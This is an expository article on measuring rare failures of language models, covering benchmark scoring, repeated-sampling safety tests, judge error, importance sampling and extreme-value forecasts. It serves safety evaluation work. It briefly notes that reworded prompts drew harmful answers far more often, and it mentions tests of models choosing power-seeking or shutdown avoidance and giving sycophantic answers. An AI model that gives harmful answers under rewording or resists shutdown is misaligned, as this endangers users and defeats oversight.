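The largest recent test of repeated success is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 short everyday questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without web search or the ability to run code.

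The main score is family pass^4, the probability that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in total. Let $c_1, \dots, c_4$ be the number of correct answers out of six for each prompt. The unbiased estimate for one family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over the 136 families. A prompt contributes a factor of 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for three or fewer (three correct answers can't contain a group of four).

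One wrong answer therefore lowers a family's score sharply. The model got 23 of 24 answers right (95.8%), but its family score drops to 0.33. A second mistake lowers it to 0.11 if it is on a different prompt, or 0.07 if it is on the same one. Faisal describes the scoring as all-or-nothing, with credit only if all 16 answers are correct. The score estimates that outcome, but the published results fit fractional credit better. The best model's 92.4% would be 125.7 of the 136 families, and all-or-nothing credit would give a whole number.

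Kelly and colleagues report that the five leading models answered 96–98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4 score, 92.4%, and a single-attempt score of 97.8%. Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on family pass^4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. All of the top five scored 100% on family pass@4, which requires only one success. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 the Family Reliability Gap. It ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for the least reliable model.

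The models can therefore answer nearly all these questions correctly, but sometimes don't. GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes are very unevenly spread. Raising its single-attempt score of 97.8% to the 16th power predicts a family score of 70%, 22 points below the actual result. That single-attempt score corresponds to about 72 wrong answers out of 3,264. If each had fallen in a different family, the family score would have been about 65%. The points it lost are equivalent to about ten whole families, which suggests roughly seven wrong answers per lost family, so the best model behaves more like Model B than Model A.

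The results do not show how often models fail on ordinary questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted failures that would look absurd. Both criteria make the exam harder for models than a random sample of simple questions. People make mistakes on it too. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, but that the raters averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt. People might not score especially high under a strict all-correct rule either.

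The exam tests everyday reliability, not safety. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, and a model that makes these mistakes need not be any more likely to explain how to make a weapon. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes it as a test of straightforward, everyday questions. The scoring could easily be applied to safety, though. A family would consist of a harmful request and three rewordings, and the model would pass only if it handled all four safely every time. This would cover attackers who repeat or rephrase a request.

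### Repeated sampling with safety prompts

Safety studies in 2026 have applied the simpler form of repetition, in which a model answers the same prompt many times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts a practice from electronics, where engineers expose components to heat, vibration or excess voltage so that faults show up sooner. Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST) sends the same prompts many times at several temperatures. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. At 0 the model should always choose the most likely token, although commercial systems can still give varying answers.

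Broadwater took 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies. Four models answered them: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. A shallow test used three answers per prompt at temperature 0. A deep test used 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. GPT-4o mini judged the answers.

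GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B had similar safety scores in the shallow test, 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. In the deep test at temperature 0, GPT-OSS-20B failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 19.5%. Broadwater concludes that shallow tests can hide important differences between models.

More repetition alone probably can't explain this. Averaging three answers per prompt gives the same expected score as averaging 100, only with more noise. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. An answer that avoids a harmful request without clearly refusing it earns half credit in the shallow test but counts as a full failure in the deep one. Rescoring the deep test's published results on the shallow scale gives 0.924 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.876 for Gemma, which are still 0.065 and 0.10 below their scores from three answers. With 270 answers per model, chance would typically shift a score by less than 0.02 if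 the answers are independent. Something else must have differed between the two runs, perhaps the judging or the way the models were served.

The study also reports that fewer prompts were free of failures in the deep test, for all four models. This is bound to happen when some prompts have a small chance of failure. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 97% chance of showing no failures in three answers (pass^3) and a 37% chance in 100 (pass^100). The drop doesn't mean that the shallow test's average was wrong. Shares of failure-free prompts are comparable only when every model has given the same number of answers.

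What counts as a failure matters a great deal in these results. The table shows the failure rates at temperature 0 under three definitions.

| Definition of failure | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content only | 1.3% | 5.4% | 4.2 |
| Harmful, or no clear refusal | 1.7% | 19.5% | 11.4 |
| Harmful, no clear refusal, or gibberish | 7.8% | 19.5% | 2.5 |

Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures were gibberish, which is rarely dangerous. Most of Gemma's were answers without a clear refusal. The judge's instructions count even a safe, academic answer to a harmful request as a failure if the model never explicitly declines. The first row is more relevant to readers who care mainly about dangerous content, and both models do considerably better there.

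Temperature mattered less than the stress-testing analogy suggests. In a preliminary run with different prompts, Gemma's failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main test, GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% to 3% as the temperature went up. Models at temperature 0 can get stuck in repetitive loops, which might account for the gibberish. The choice of prompts had a bigger effect. At temperature 0, Gemma failed 5.5% of the time on the preliminary prompts and 19.5% on the main ones.

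A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), describes a version with the same four models and about 225 prompts. It also reports a check for copies of a stored answer, which would make a model seem perfectly consistent. The preliminary run had no such copies, since all 100 samples were distinct for every combination of prompt and temperature.

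Asking a model the same prompt repeatedly is inexpensive. For 225 prompts, Broadwater puts the cost per model at about $0.06 with three answers per prompt and $0.95 with 50. The overall failure rate settles after 20 to 50 answers per prompt, but 50 answers can still miss failures on an individual prompt. If a prompt's true failure probability is 2%, there is a 36% chance that none of its 50 answers will fail.

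Broadwater also multiplies failure rates by the number of requests, which gives about 19,500 expected failures per 100,000 requests for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS-20B. These figures apply to a service whose users send only prompts like these 90. Most people's requests are harmless, so the number for an ordinary product would depend mainly on how many users ask for something dangerous. To estimate that number, a developer with a fixed budget should usually spend it on more prompts rather than more answers per prompt, because extra answers don't reduce the variance between prompts.

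### Judge errors and ambiguous prompts

One objection to pass^k is that judge errors can lower a model's score. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of a perfect model's answers at random, the model's average score is 99%. At $k = 16$, the number of correct answers that family pass^4 requires, its score is $0.99^{16} = 85.1\%$. The top five models averaged almost exactly that on Humanity's First Exam, so in principle judge errors alone could produce a result like theirs. At $k = 100$, the perfect model would score 37%.

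Ambiguous prompts can have an even larger effect. If a question has two sensible readings and the judge accepts only one, a model that picks each reading half the time scores 50% on a single attempt but 6% on pass^4.

Faulty reference answers are also common in difficult tests. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert knowledge, and found that 16 had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. But these errors don't accumulate when a question is repeated, because a model that always gives the true answer is marked wrong every time. If 1% of prompts have a wrong reference answer, a perfect model scores 99% at every $k$. So a strict score is much more sensitive to judges that err at random than to judges that are always wrong about the same prompts.

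The results on Humanity's First Exam limit how high the judge's random error rate can be. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 92.4% would be very surprising if the ceiling were 85.1%. If that model had made no mistakes, a random error rate of about 0.5% would explain all the points it lost. The real rate is probably lower, because the answers are short and easy to check and the lost points are concentrated in a few families. Judge errors therefore can't explain most of the gap for Claude Fable 5.2 or the weaker models.

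Testers can also have a person recheck every failure, because strong models fail so rarely. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that means about 72 answers. If the judge's false-alarm rate is known and the same for every prompt, dividing the score by $0.99^{16}$ (for a rate of 1%) corrects for false alarms on average. For ambiguous prompts, the best remedy is to rewrite them or accept both readings. Some of the lost points are deserved, though, because a product that interprets the same prompt differently each time is unreliable.

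Worst-of-k has the same weakness with graded scores, because the lowest of 16 grades may be low partly because the judge was harsh on that answer. If a model's answers are all equally good and the judge's grades are normally distributed around their true quality with a standard deviation of 0.05, worst-of-16 will be about 0.09 below the true quality. This may explain part of the decline in curves like HealthBench's.

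Safety tests are more prone to judging errors than tests with short factual answers, because deciding whether a reply is harmful takes more judgement than checking a number. Rechecking only the failures would also miss harmful answers that the judge passed, which inflate pass^k. Broadwater reviewed 100 of the 72,620 judged answers by hand and recommends a further check of the boundary between clear and unclear refusals. A sample of 100 is too small for a strict score. Even if it contained no mistakes, the judge's true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. If those errors were random false alarms, a perfectly safe model would score only 61% at $k = 16$.

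## Estimating failures too rare for the test set

Even with a perfect judge, a benchmark of a few hundred prompts will usually miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 answers. A product with that failure rate and a million requests a day would produce about 100 failures a day. Rescoring the same answers can't reveal failures that aren't among them. Testers need either many more answers or a way to learn about rare failures from conditions in which failures are more common.

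### What a clean test rules out

Suppose each of $n$ answers fails independently with probability $p$. The chance that none of them fails is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for drug trials in which no patient had a suspected side effect. It also advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects.

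For the 313 StrongREJECT prompts, the bound is 0.95%, so a model that answers all of them safely could still fail almost once in 100 answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would answer all 313 safely 73% of the time. The table shows how many safe answers, with no failures, are needed to rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence.

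| Failure rate | Clean answers needed to rule it out | Failures per day at a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10 |

Measuring a failure rate takes more data than showing that it is below a given level. An estimate with a standard error of 10% of the rate needs about 100 observed failures, which means about a million answers if the model fails once in 10,000.

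It is also hard to show that a developer has made a model safer. By Kaur's figures, a model has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts if its failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and a 77% chance if the rate is 1 in 2,000, so a clean result is only weak evidence that the rate has halved. A single failure would be somewhat stronger evidence that it has not. When the rates being compared are near 1%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a failure. Kaur therefore defends benchmarks of this size for common kinds of harm but considers them far too small for rare ones.

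The rule of three assumes independent trials, but benchmark prompts often come in families that share a template. If the 313 prompts came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the standard correction would treat them as about 165 independent prompts, and the bound would rise to roughly 1.8%. Kaur describes this correction as a rough guide for rare events, though clustering always makes a result with no failures more likely.

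Broadwater's estimates of failures per 100,000 requests assume that failures are independent. The average number of failures per day doesn't depend on that assumption, but the variation from day to day does. With independent failures and an average of 100 a day, about 95% of days would have between 80 and 120. If a news story leads thousands of people to ask the same risky question, the same long-run average could come from weeks with few failures and one day with very many.

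### Ten thousand answers per prompt

The most direct way to find rare failures is to collect far more answers. Angell and colleagues gave the 313 StrongREJECT prompts to five small open models, without trying to trick them. For each prompt, they generated one answer by choosing the most likely token at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer.

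| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These shares estimate the average of $1 - \text{pass}^k$ at $k = 10{,}000$, so some increase was inevitable, but its size shows that most of the prompts Llama-3.1-8B seemed to refuse reliably had a small but real chance of a harmful answer. The number of answers also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer prompts than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 answers per prompt.

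Judge errors could produce a similar pattern. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would have at least one flagged answer on 63% of prompts, almost exactly the figure for Qwen2.5-7B. The result for Olmo-3-7B is evidence against an error rate that high. If false alarms were equally likely on every prompt, a rate above about 2 in 100,000 would have led to flags on more than the observed 17.9% of Olmo's prompts. The judge could still make more mistakes with the other models, for instance if they write more borderline answers.

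### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers for every prompt takes a lot of compute, and is still too few to estimate rates well below 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling, an old technique for estimating the probability of rare events, draws answers from a different source that fails more often, then corrects the estimate for the difference between the two sources.

Let $p(x \mid c)$ be the probability that the target model gives answer $x$ to prompt $c$, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if the judge counts the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. The per-prompt failure probability is the total probability of all harmful answers:

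$$Q(c) = \sum_x p(x \mid c)\, h(x)$$

Now take a second model, called the proposal, which gives answer $x$ with probability $q(x \mid c)$. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q$ leaves the sum unchanged:

$$Q(c) = \sum_x q(x \mid c)\, \frac{p(x \mid c)}{q(x \mid c)}\, h(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x \mid c)}{q(x \mid c)}\, h(x)\right]$$

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the proposal, so testers can estimate it with $k$ of those answers:

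$$\widehat{Q}(c) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\, h(x_i)$$

An answer's weight is the ratio $p/q$. If the proposal gives a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the target does, that answer has a weight of 0.001. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the target can. Angell and colleagues use a less safe version of the target model as the proposal.

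Suppose the target fails once in 10,000 answers, the proposal fails once in 10, and every harmful answer has a weight of 0.001. Among 1,000 answers from the proposal, about 100 are harmful, so the estimate of the target's failure rate is $100 \times 0.001 / 1{,}000 = 0.0001$, with a standard error of about 9% of that value. Sampling the target directly would take about 1.1 million answers to reach the same precision.

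Real savings are smaller because the weights vary. If a few answers have very large weights, the estimate depends mostly on whether the sample includes them. In theory, the best proposal would produce only the target's harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight would then equal $Q(c)$, and a single answer would give the exact result. Nobody can build that proposal without knowing which answers are harmful, so Angell and colleagues compare many candidates on a tenth of the prompts and choose the one that comes closest.

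With 500 to 1,000 answers per prompt, the method's estimates generally matched those from direct sampling with 10,000 answers, 10 to 20 times as many. The method also worked for two kinds of misbehaviour on harmless prompts, excessive agreement with the user and invented facts. In both cases it was never less accurate than direct sampling, and it helped most when the misbehaviour was rare.

The true saving could be larger, but a reference of 10,000 answers is too small to show a much larger one. The same reference also limits how much we can trust the lowest estimates. Ten failures in 10,000 answers are compatible with true rates from 0.05% to 0.18%, and the comparison left out prompts on which direct sampling found no failures. For one question about making someone feel inferior, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, which is too low for any direct test to check.

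### When the proposal fails in different ways

A proposal can fail often and still rarely produce the kinds of failure that matter for the target. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) tested this with security flaws in code written by versions of Qwen3-8B. It estimated 41 failure rates and compared each with a direct count.

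Importance sampling did well on one-line completions, where each failure takes a single form. The best version was typically off by a factor of about 1.2. Some estimates were badly wrong for whole functions, which can fail in several ways. In one case, the direct count gave a failure rate of about 1 in 8,000, but the proposal produced none of the failing programs found in that count. The importance-sampling estimate was 1.3% of the true figure, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2% of that figure. The interval was misleadingly narrow because it reflected only the failures in the sample. In another case, a single rare failure with a large weight pushed the estimate to 11 times the direct count.

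This is consistent with the proof that importance sampling is correct on average. If the proposal produces an important kind of failure once in a million answers, nearly every sample of practical size will give an estimate that is too low, and a rare one will give one that is far too high.

Reichherzer and colleagues propose an alternative that measures the failure rate where failures are common, estimates how quickly that rate falls as the model becomes safer, and extends the trend to the target. Its estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 of the 41 cases. The two largest errors were estimates eight times too low and five times too high. Importance sampling was more accurate when its proposal distribution covered nearly all of the target's kinds of failure.

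Testers can't tell how good that coverage is without the direct sampling they hoped to avoid. They can still run both methods on the same answers, as Reichherzer and colleagues do, and treat any disagreement as a warning. The study covered one small model and short pieces of code, and did not use the proposals of Angell and colleagues, which might cover more kinds of failure. Both methods also need the model's exact token probabilities, so outsiders can't normally apply them to a commercial model.

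### Searching for prompts that fail

Importance sampling also works for prompts. If a few prompts cause most of the failures, testers can try those prompts more often and give each resulting failure less weight. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. "Five nines" means a success rate of 99.999%.

They turned each of nine grade-school maths problems into a template whose names and numbers could vary, which produced about 100,000 versions per problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered them. Each model's final answer was the majority vote of 4 to 24 attempts.

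Failures clustered on particular inputs. In a problem about coloured juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7, one of 31 possible values, so the failure rate with that fraction was more than 100 times as high as with the others. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had trouble with a recipe problem whenever the ratio included exactly one part water, because it tended to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily.

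Kim and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to find such patterns. It starts by choosing every value with equal probability. After each round of testing, it calculates each value's share of the failures, weighted to correct for the current sampling, and moves the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares. After ten rounds, most of the prompts come from the areas where the model fails. The team then mixes in between 10% and 50% of prompts from the original distribution. With 10%, no failure can have a weight above 10, so a few unusual failures can't dominate the estimate.

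The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem with a majority vote of 16. With a vote of four on the same problem, there was almost no saving. Most savings were above a factor of two, but some were close to one, mainly where failures were common and spread over many prompts. Voting helps because it removes random errors and leaves the mistakes a model makes repeatedly.

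The estimates separated models that would score the same on an ordinary benchmark. On one problem, with a vote of 16, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 0.033% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.061%, so all three were more than 99.9% accurate. Over a million questions, that is about 250 failures for the best model and 610 for the worst.

The study does not quite reach five nines (99.999% reliability). The lowest nonzero failure rate was 0.017%, or 99.983% reliability. For combinations of model and problem with no failures, the paper reports an upper limit of 0.00053% on the failure rate. That would qualify if it were based on a million newly generated answers, but it is based on a million draws from a store of saved answers.

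The study also didn't test safety. Safety failures seem to cluster in a similar way. In Broadwater's repeated-sampling study, 81.7% of prompt-model combinations had no failures in three attempts, and a small group of prompts accounted for most of the failures. But requests for harmful help have no ready-made list of numbers to vary, so someone would have to decide which features matter, such as topic, language or claimed profession, and the search could find patterns only in those. Majority voting is also unusual in chat products, where a user normally sees one answer and a random slip does as much damage as a consistent mistake.

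### Forecasting the worst of many future prompts

The methods so far estimate failure rates for prompts that testers can already write down. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead try to forecast, from a few hundred test prompts, how bad the worst of 100,000 future prompts will be.

Their answer comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest of many random values. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a high value falls exponentially. They first convert each per-prompt failure probability $p$ into a score:

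$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$, and it spreads out both very small probabilities and those close to 1. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$. If the Gumbel assumption holds, the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line for high scores:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set. The worst of $n$ future prompts should lie roughly where the share is $1/n$. Setting $\log S = -\log n$ and solving for the score gives

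$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

For example, suppose the worst prompt in a test of 1,000 has a failure probability of 1%, or $10^{-2}$, and the tenth worst has 0.1%, or $10^{-3}$. For simplicity, we draw the line through just these two points. A tenfold drop in the share of prompts then shrinks the exponent by a third, from −3 to −2. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the worst prompt's exponent by another third.

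| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 26% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Repeated sampling would have taken too much compute at this scale, so for most tests they instead calculated the probability that the model would write one specific harmful sentence. This measure leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

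The extreme-value forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores missed by 2.4. The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If this figure and the 1.7 average describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger test sets reduced the average error, to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude with 1,000 prompts. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so their errors were more often on the cautious side.

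Results were much better when the probabilities were larger. In a smaller test, the team sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, compared with about three for assuming that the worst future prompt would be no worse than the worst test prompt. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the prompts were 100,000 different sets of instructions for an AI assistant.

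Besides the worst prompt, many prompts that each rarely fail can together create a large risk. If 100,000 prompts each have a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk from 1,000 test prompts, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

### A test on reworded prompts

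Efficient estimates of each prompt's failure probability could replace the stand-in sentence. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate this probability for 7,725 prompts, 25 rewordings of each of 309 StrongREJECT questions. Direct sampling supported the estimates for the worst rewordings. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each prompt 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of a sample of original questions and to 61% of their worst rewordings.

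They then put 30% of the prompts in a test set and treated the other 70% as future prompts. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test prompts with a failure probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ future prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$P(\text{worst of } n > \tau) = 1 - F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if 1% of the test prompts exceed a threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 future prompts will too. The forecasts closely followed the results for the held-back prompts at several thresholds.

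This is an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The paper refers to extreme value theory but uses the observed shares directly, so it can't forecast a prompt worse than any in the test set. The split also seems to have been random across all 7,725 prompts. If so, nearly every question had some rewordings in the test set and others among the future prompts. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar questions, but it doesn't show how well the method would work for new questions.

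### Future prompts and the shape of the tail

All these forecasts assume that future prompts will come from the same mix as the test prompts. Kaur points out that without some such assumption, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use, because the failures could all be in areas that the test barely covers. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user requests and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. That is unsurprising, since most users don't ask for anything harmful. The comparison also doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble what attackers send.

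Attackers matter most here because they change their methods. Suppose a product receives a million requests a day and fails on 1 in 100,000, or ten a day. If a new trick that works half the time then appears in 1 in 10,000 requests, it adds 50 failures a day. Extrapolating from last month's prompts would not have predicted them. Jones and colleagues study only changes in the number of prompts, and suggest that developers update their forecasts as real requests come in.

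A forecast can go wrong even if the mix stays the same, because the fitted line may not continue. In the two-point example, if the worst test prompt had a failure probability of 0.5% instead of 1%, the forecast for a million prompts would fall from 26% to 9%. If the probability were 2%, the forecast would be 49%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity, but ten is still very few. Even with 100 tail outputs in each sample, Zhou's data showed an apparent change in the shape of a tail that vanished with more data.

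A rare type of prompt can also make the line's predictions wrong. If one prompt in 50,000 makes a model fail every time, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including one, while a million future prompts would contain about 20. Kim and colleagues found maths failures that depended heavily on single numbers, which shows that models can have weaknesses this narrow.

Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts with only slightly more extrapolation. That may be true on their logarithmic scale, but nobody has checked it. Checking it would mean testing the method's tail calibration, which is how well its forecasts match outcomes above a high threshold.

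### Judge errors at very low rates

When failures are very rare, even a judge that seldom raises false alarms can greatly overestimate the failure rate. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge catches every harmful answer but also flags one harmless answer in 1,000. Among a million answers, it flags 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. About nine in ten flagged answers are therefore false alarms, and the measured failure rate is about 11 times the true one.

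If $f$ is the false-alarm rate and $s$ the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, the measured rate $m$ and the true rate $p$ are related by

$$m = sp + (1 - p)f, \qquad p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

The second formula corrects the error in principle, but it needs an extremely precise value for $f$. In the example, the measured rate is 0.11%. If the testers know only that the false-alarm rate is between 0.09% and 0.11%, the corrected failure rate could be anything from zero to 0.02%, twice the true value. Even that precision would require reliable human labels for about 100,000 harmless answers.

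Importance sampling does not remove the problem and can make it more erratic. Suppose the target refuses a request almost every time, while the proposal refuses it only 10% of the time. A refusal from the proposal has an average weight of about 10. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 1,000 answers, that mistake adds $10/1{,}000 = 1\%$ to the estimate, which is 100 times the true rate in the example.

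Rechecking every flagged answer by hand is still practical here, because people would read only about 1,100 out of a million. With importance sampling, they could start with the answers that have the largest weights.

Missed failures are harder to correct for. If the judge catches only half of the harmful answers, a clean test of 313 prompts rules out only rates above about 1.9%, twice the usual bound. In the test of a million answers, the 50 missed failures would be among almost 999,000 unflagged answers, or about one in 20,000. A person who read 1,000 of those at random would have only a 5% chance of finding one. It works better to have the judge score every answer and have a person read those just below the threshold, but this finds only the failures that the judge came close to flagging.

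## Calibration for extreme outcomes and the cost of training for it

A single forecast of how often or how badly an AI model will fail can be right or wrong by luck, so testers have to compare many forecasts with what happened to judge the method behind them. Weather forecasters do this routinely, and some have also measured what a forecasting model gains and loses from being trained to do better on extremes. Those experiments used forecasts of wind speed, so they are evidence only about the statistics. Nobody seems to have repeated them with forecasts of harmful AI output.

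### Calibration and proper scores

People can take calibrated forecasts at face value, because a gale occurs on about a fifth of the days given a 20% chance of one.

A forecast that covers every possible wind speed is a distribution $F$, where $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the speed is at most $z$. After observing the actual speed $y$, forecasters compute $F(y)$, the probability integral transform (PIT). For example, if the forecast gave a 70% chance of at most 8 m/s and the actual speed was 8 m/s, the PIT is 0.7. Over many calibrated forecasts, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth are below 0.1 and half are below 0.5. If too many are close to 1, the wind was unexpectedly strong too often.

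Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone who issues the long-run distribution of wind speeds every morning is calibrated, but can't help a ferry company decide whether to sail tomorrow. Forecasters therefore also use scoring rules, which turn a forecast and an outcome into a penalty $S(F, y)$. A scoring rule is proper if nobody can lower their average penalty by stating something other than the true distribution $G$:

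$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G}[S(G, Y)] \le \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G}[S(F, Y)] \quad \text{for every } F$$

A popular proper scoring rule is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big[F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le z\}\big]^2 \, dz$$

At every speed $z$, the formula compares the forecast probability that the wind is at most $z$ with the outcome, which is 1 if the wind was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to 4 m/s and 8 m/s, and the wind blows at 8 m/s. Between those speeds, the forecast probability is 0.5 and the outcome is 0, so the squared error is 0.25. Multiplying by the 4 m/s range gives a CRPS of 1 m/s. A confident forecast of 8 m/s would have scored 0, and a confident forecast of 4 m/s would have scored 4 m/s.

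### The forecaster's dilemma

The public mostly asks about forecasts after a disaster. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter because they had not warned the public before the L'Aquila earthquake (a higher court later acquitted them). *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts only after extreme events favours people who exaggerate.

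In the simulation, each outcome has a predictable part with variance 1/3 and an unpredictable part with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and states the correct distribution. The uninformed forecaster states the long-run distribution every time. The extremist knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast, a shift of 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes.

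| Forecaster | CRPS, all 10,000 cases | CRPS, only the highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Uninformed | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist has by far the worst score overall but the best on the extreme cases. Extreme outcomes are partly bad luck. Outcomes in the highest 5% average about 2.1, but their predictable part averages only about 0.7. The perfect forecast is therefore about 1.4 too low in these cases, while the extremist's is only about 1.1 too high. If outcomes are highly predictable, the problem disappears because the perfect forecaster predicts most extremes.

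Giving extreme outcomes more weight, instead of discarding the others, causes the same problem. Multiplying a proper score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome makes the best forecast a density proportional to $w(y)\,g(y)$ instead of the true density $g(y)$. If the weight is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, the best strategy is to predict an extreme outcome every day.

Training a model on a score that gives extra weight to extreme outcomes makes it predict them too often. In *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds*, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025) trained a wind model on a version of the CRPS that gave more weight to days with strong winds. On the windiest days of the test period, its CRPS was 26% better than that of a model trained on the ordinary CRPS. But it predicted strong winds far too often, and its error score for predicting whether they would occur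 was 18% worse. Wessel and colleagues note that adding extra copies of extreme cases to the training data has a similar effect.

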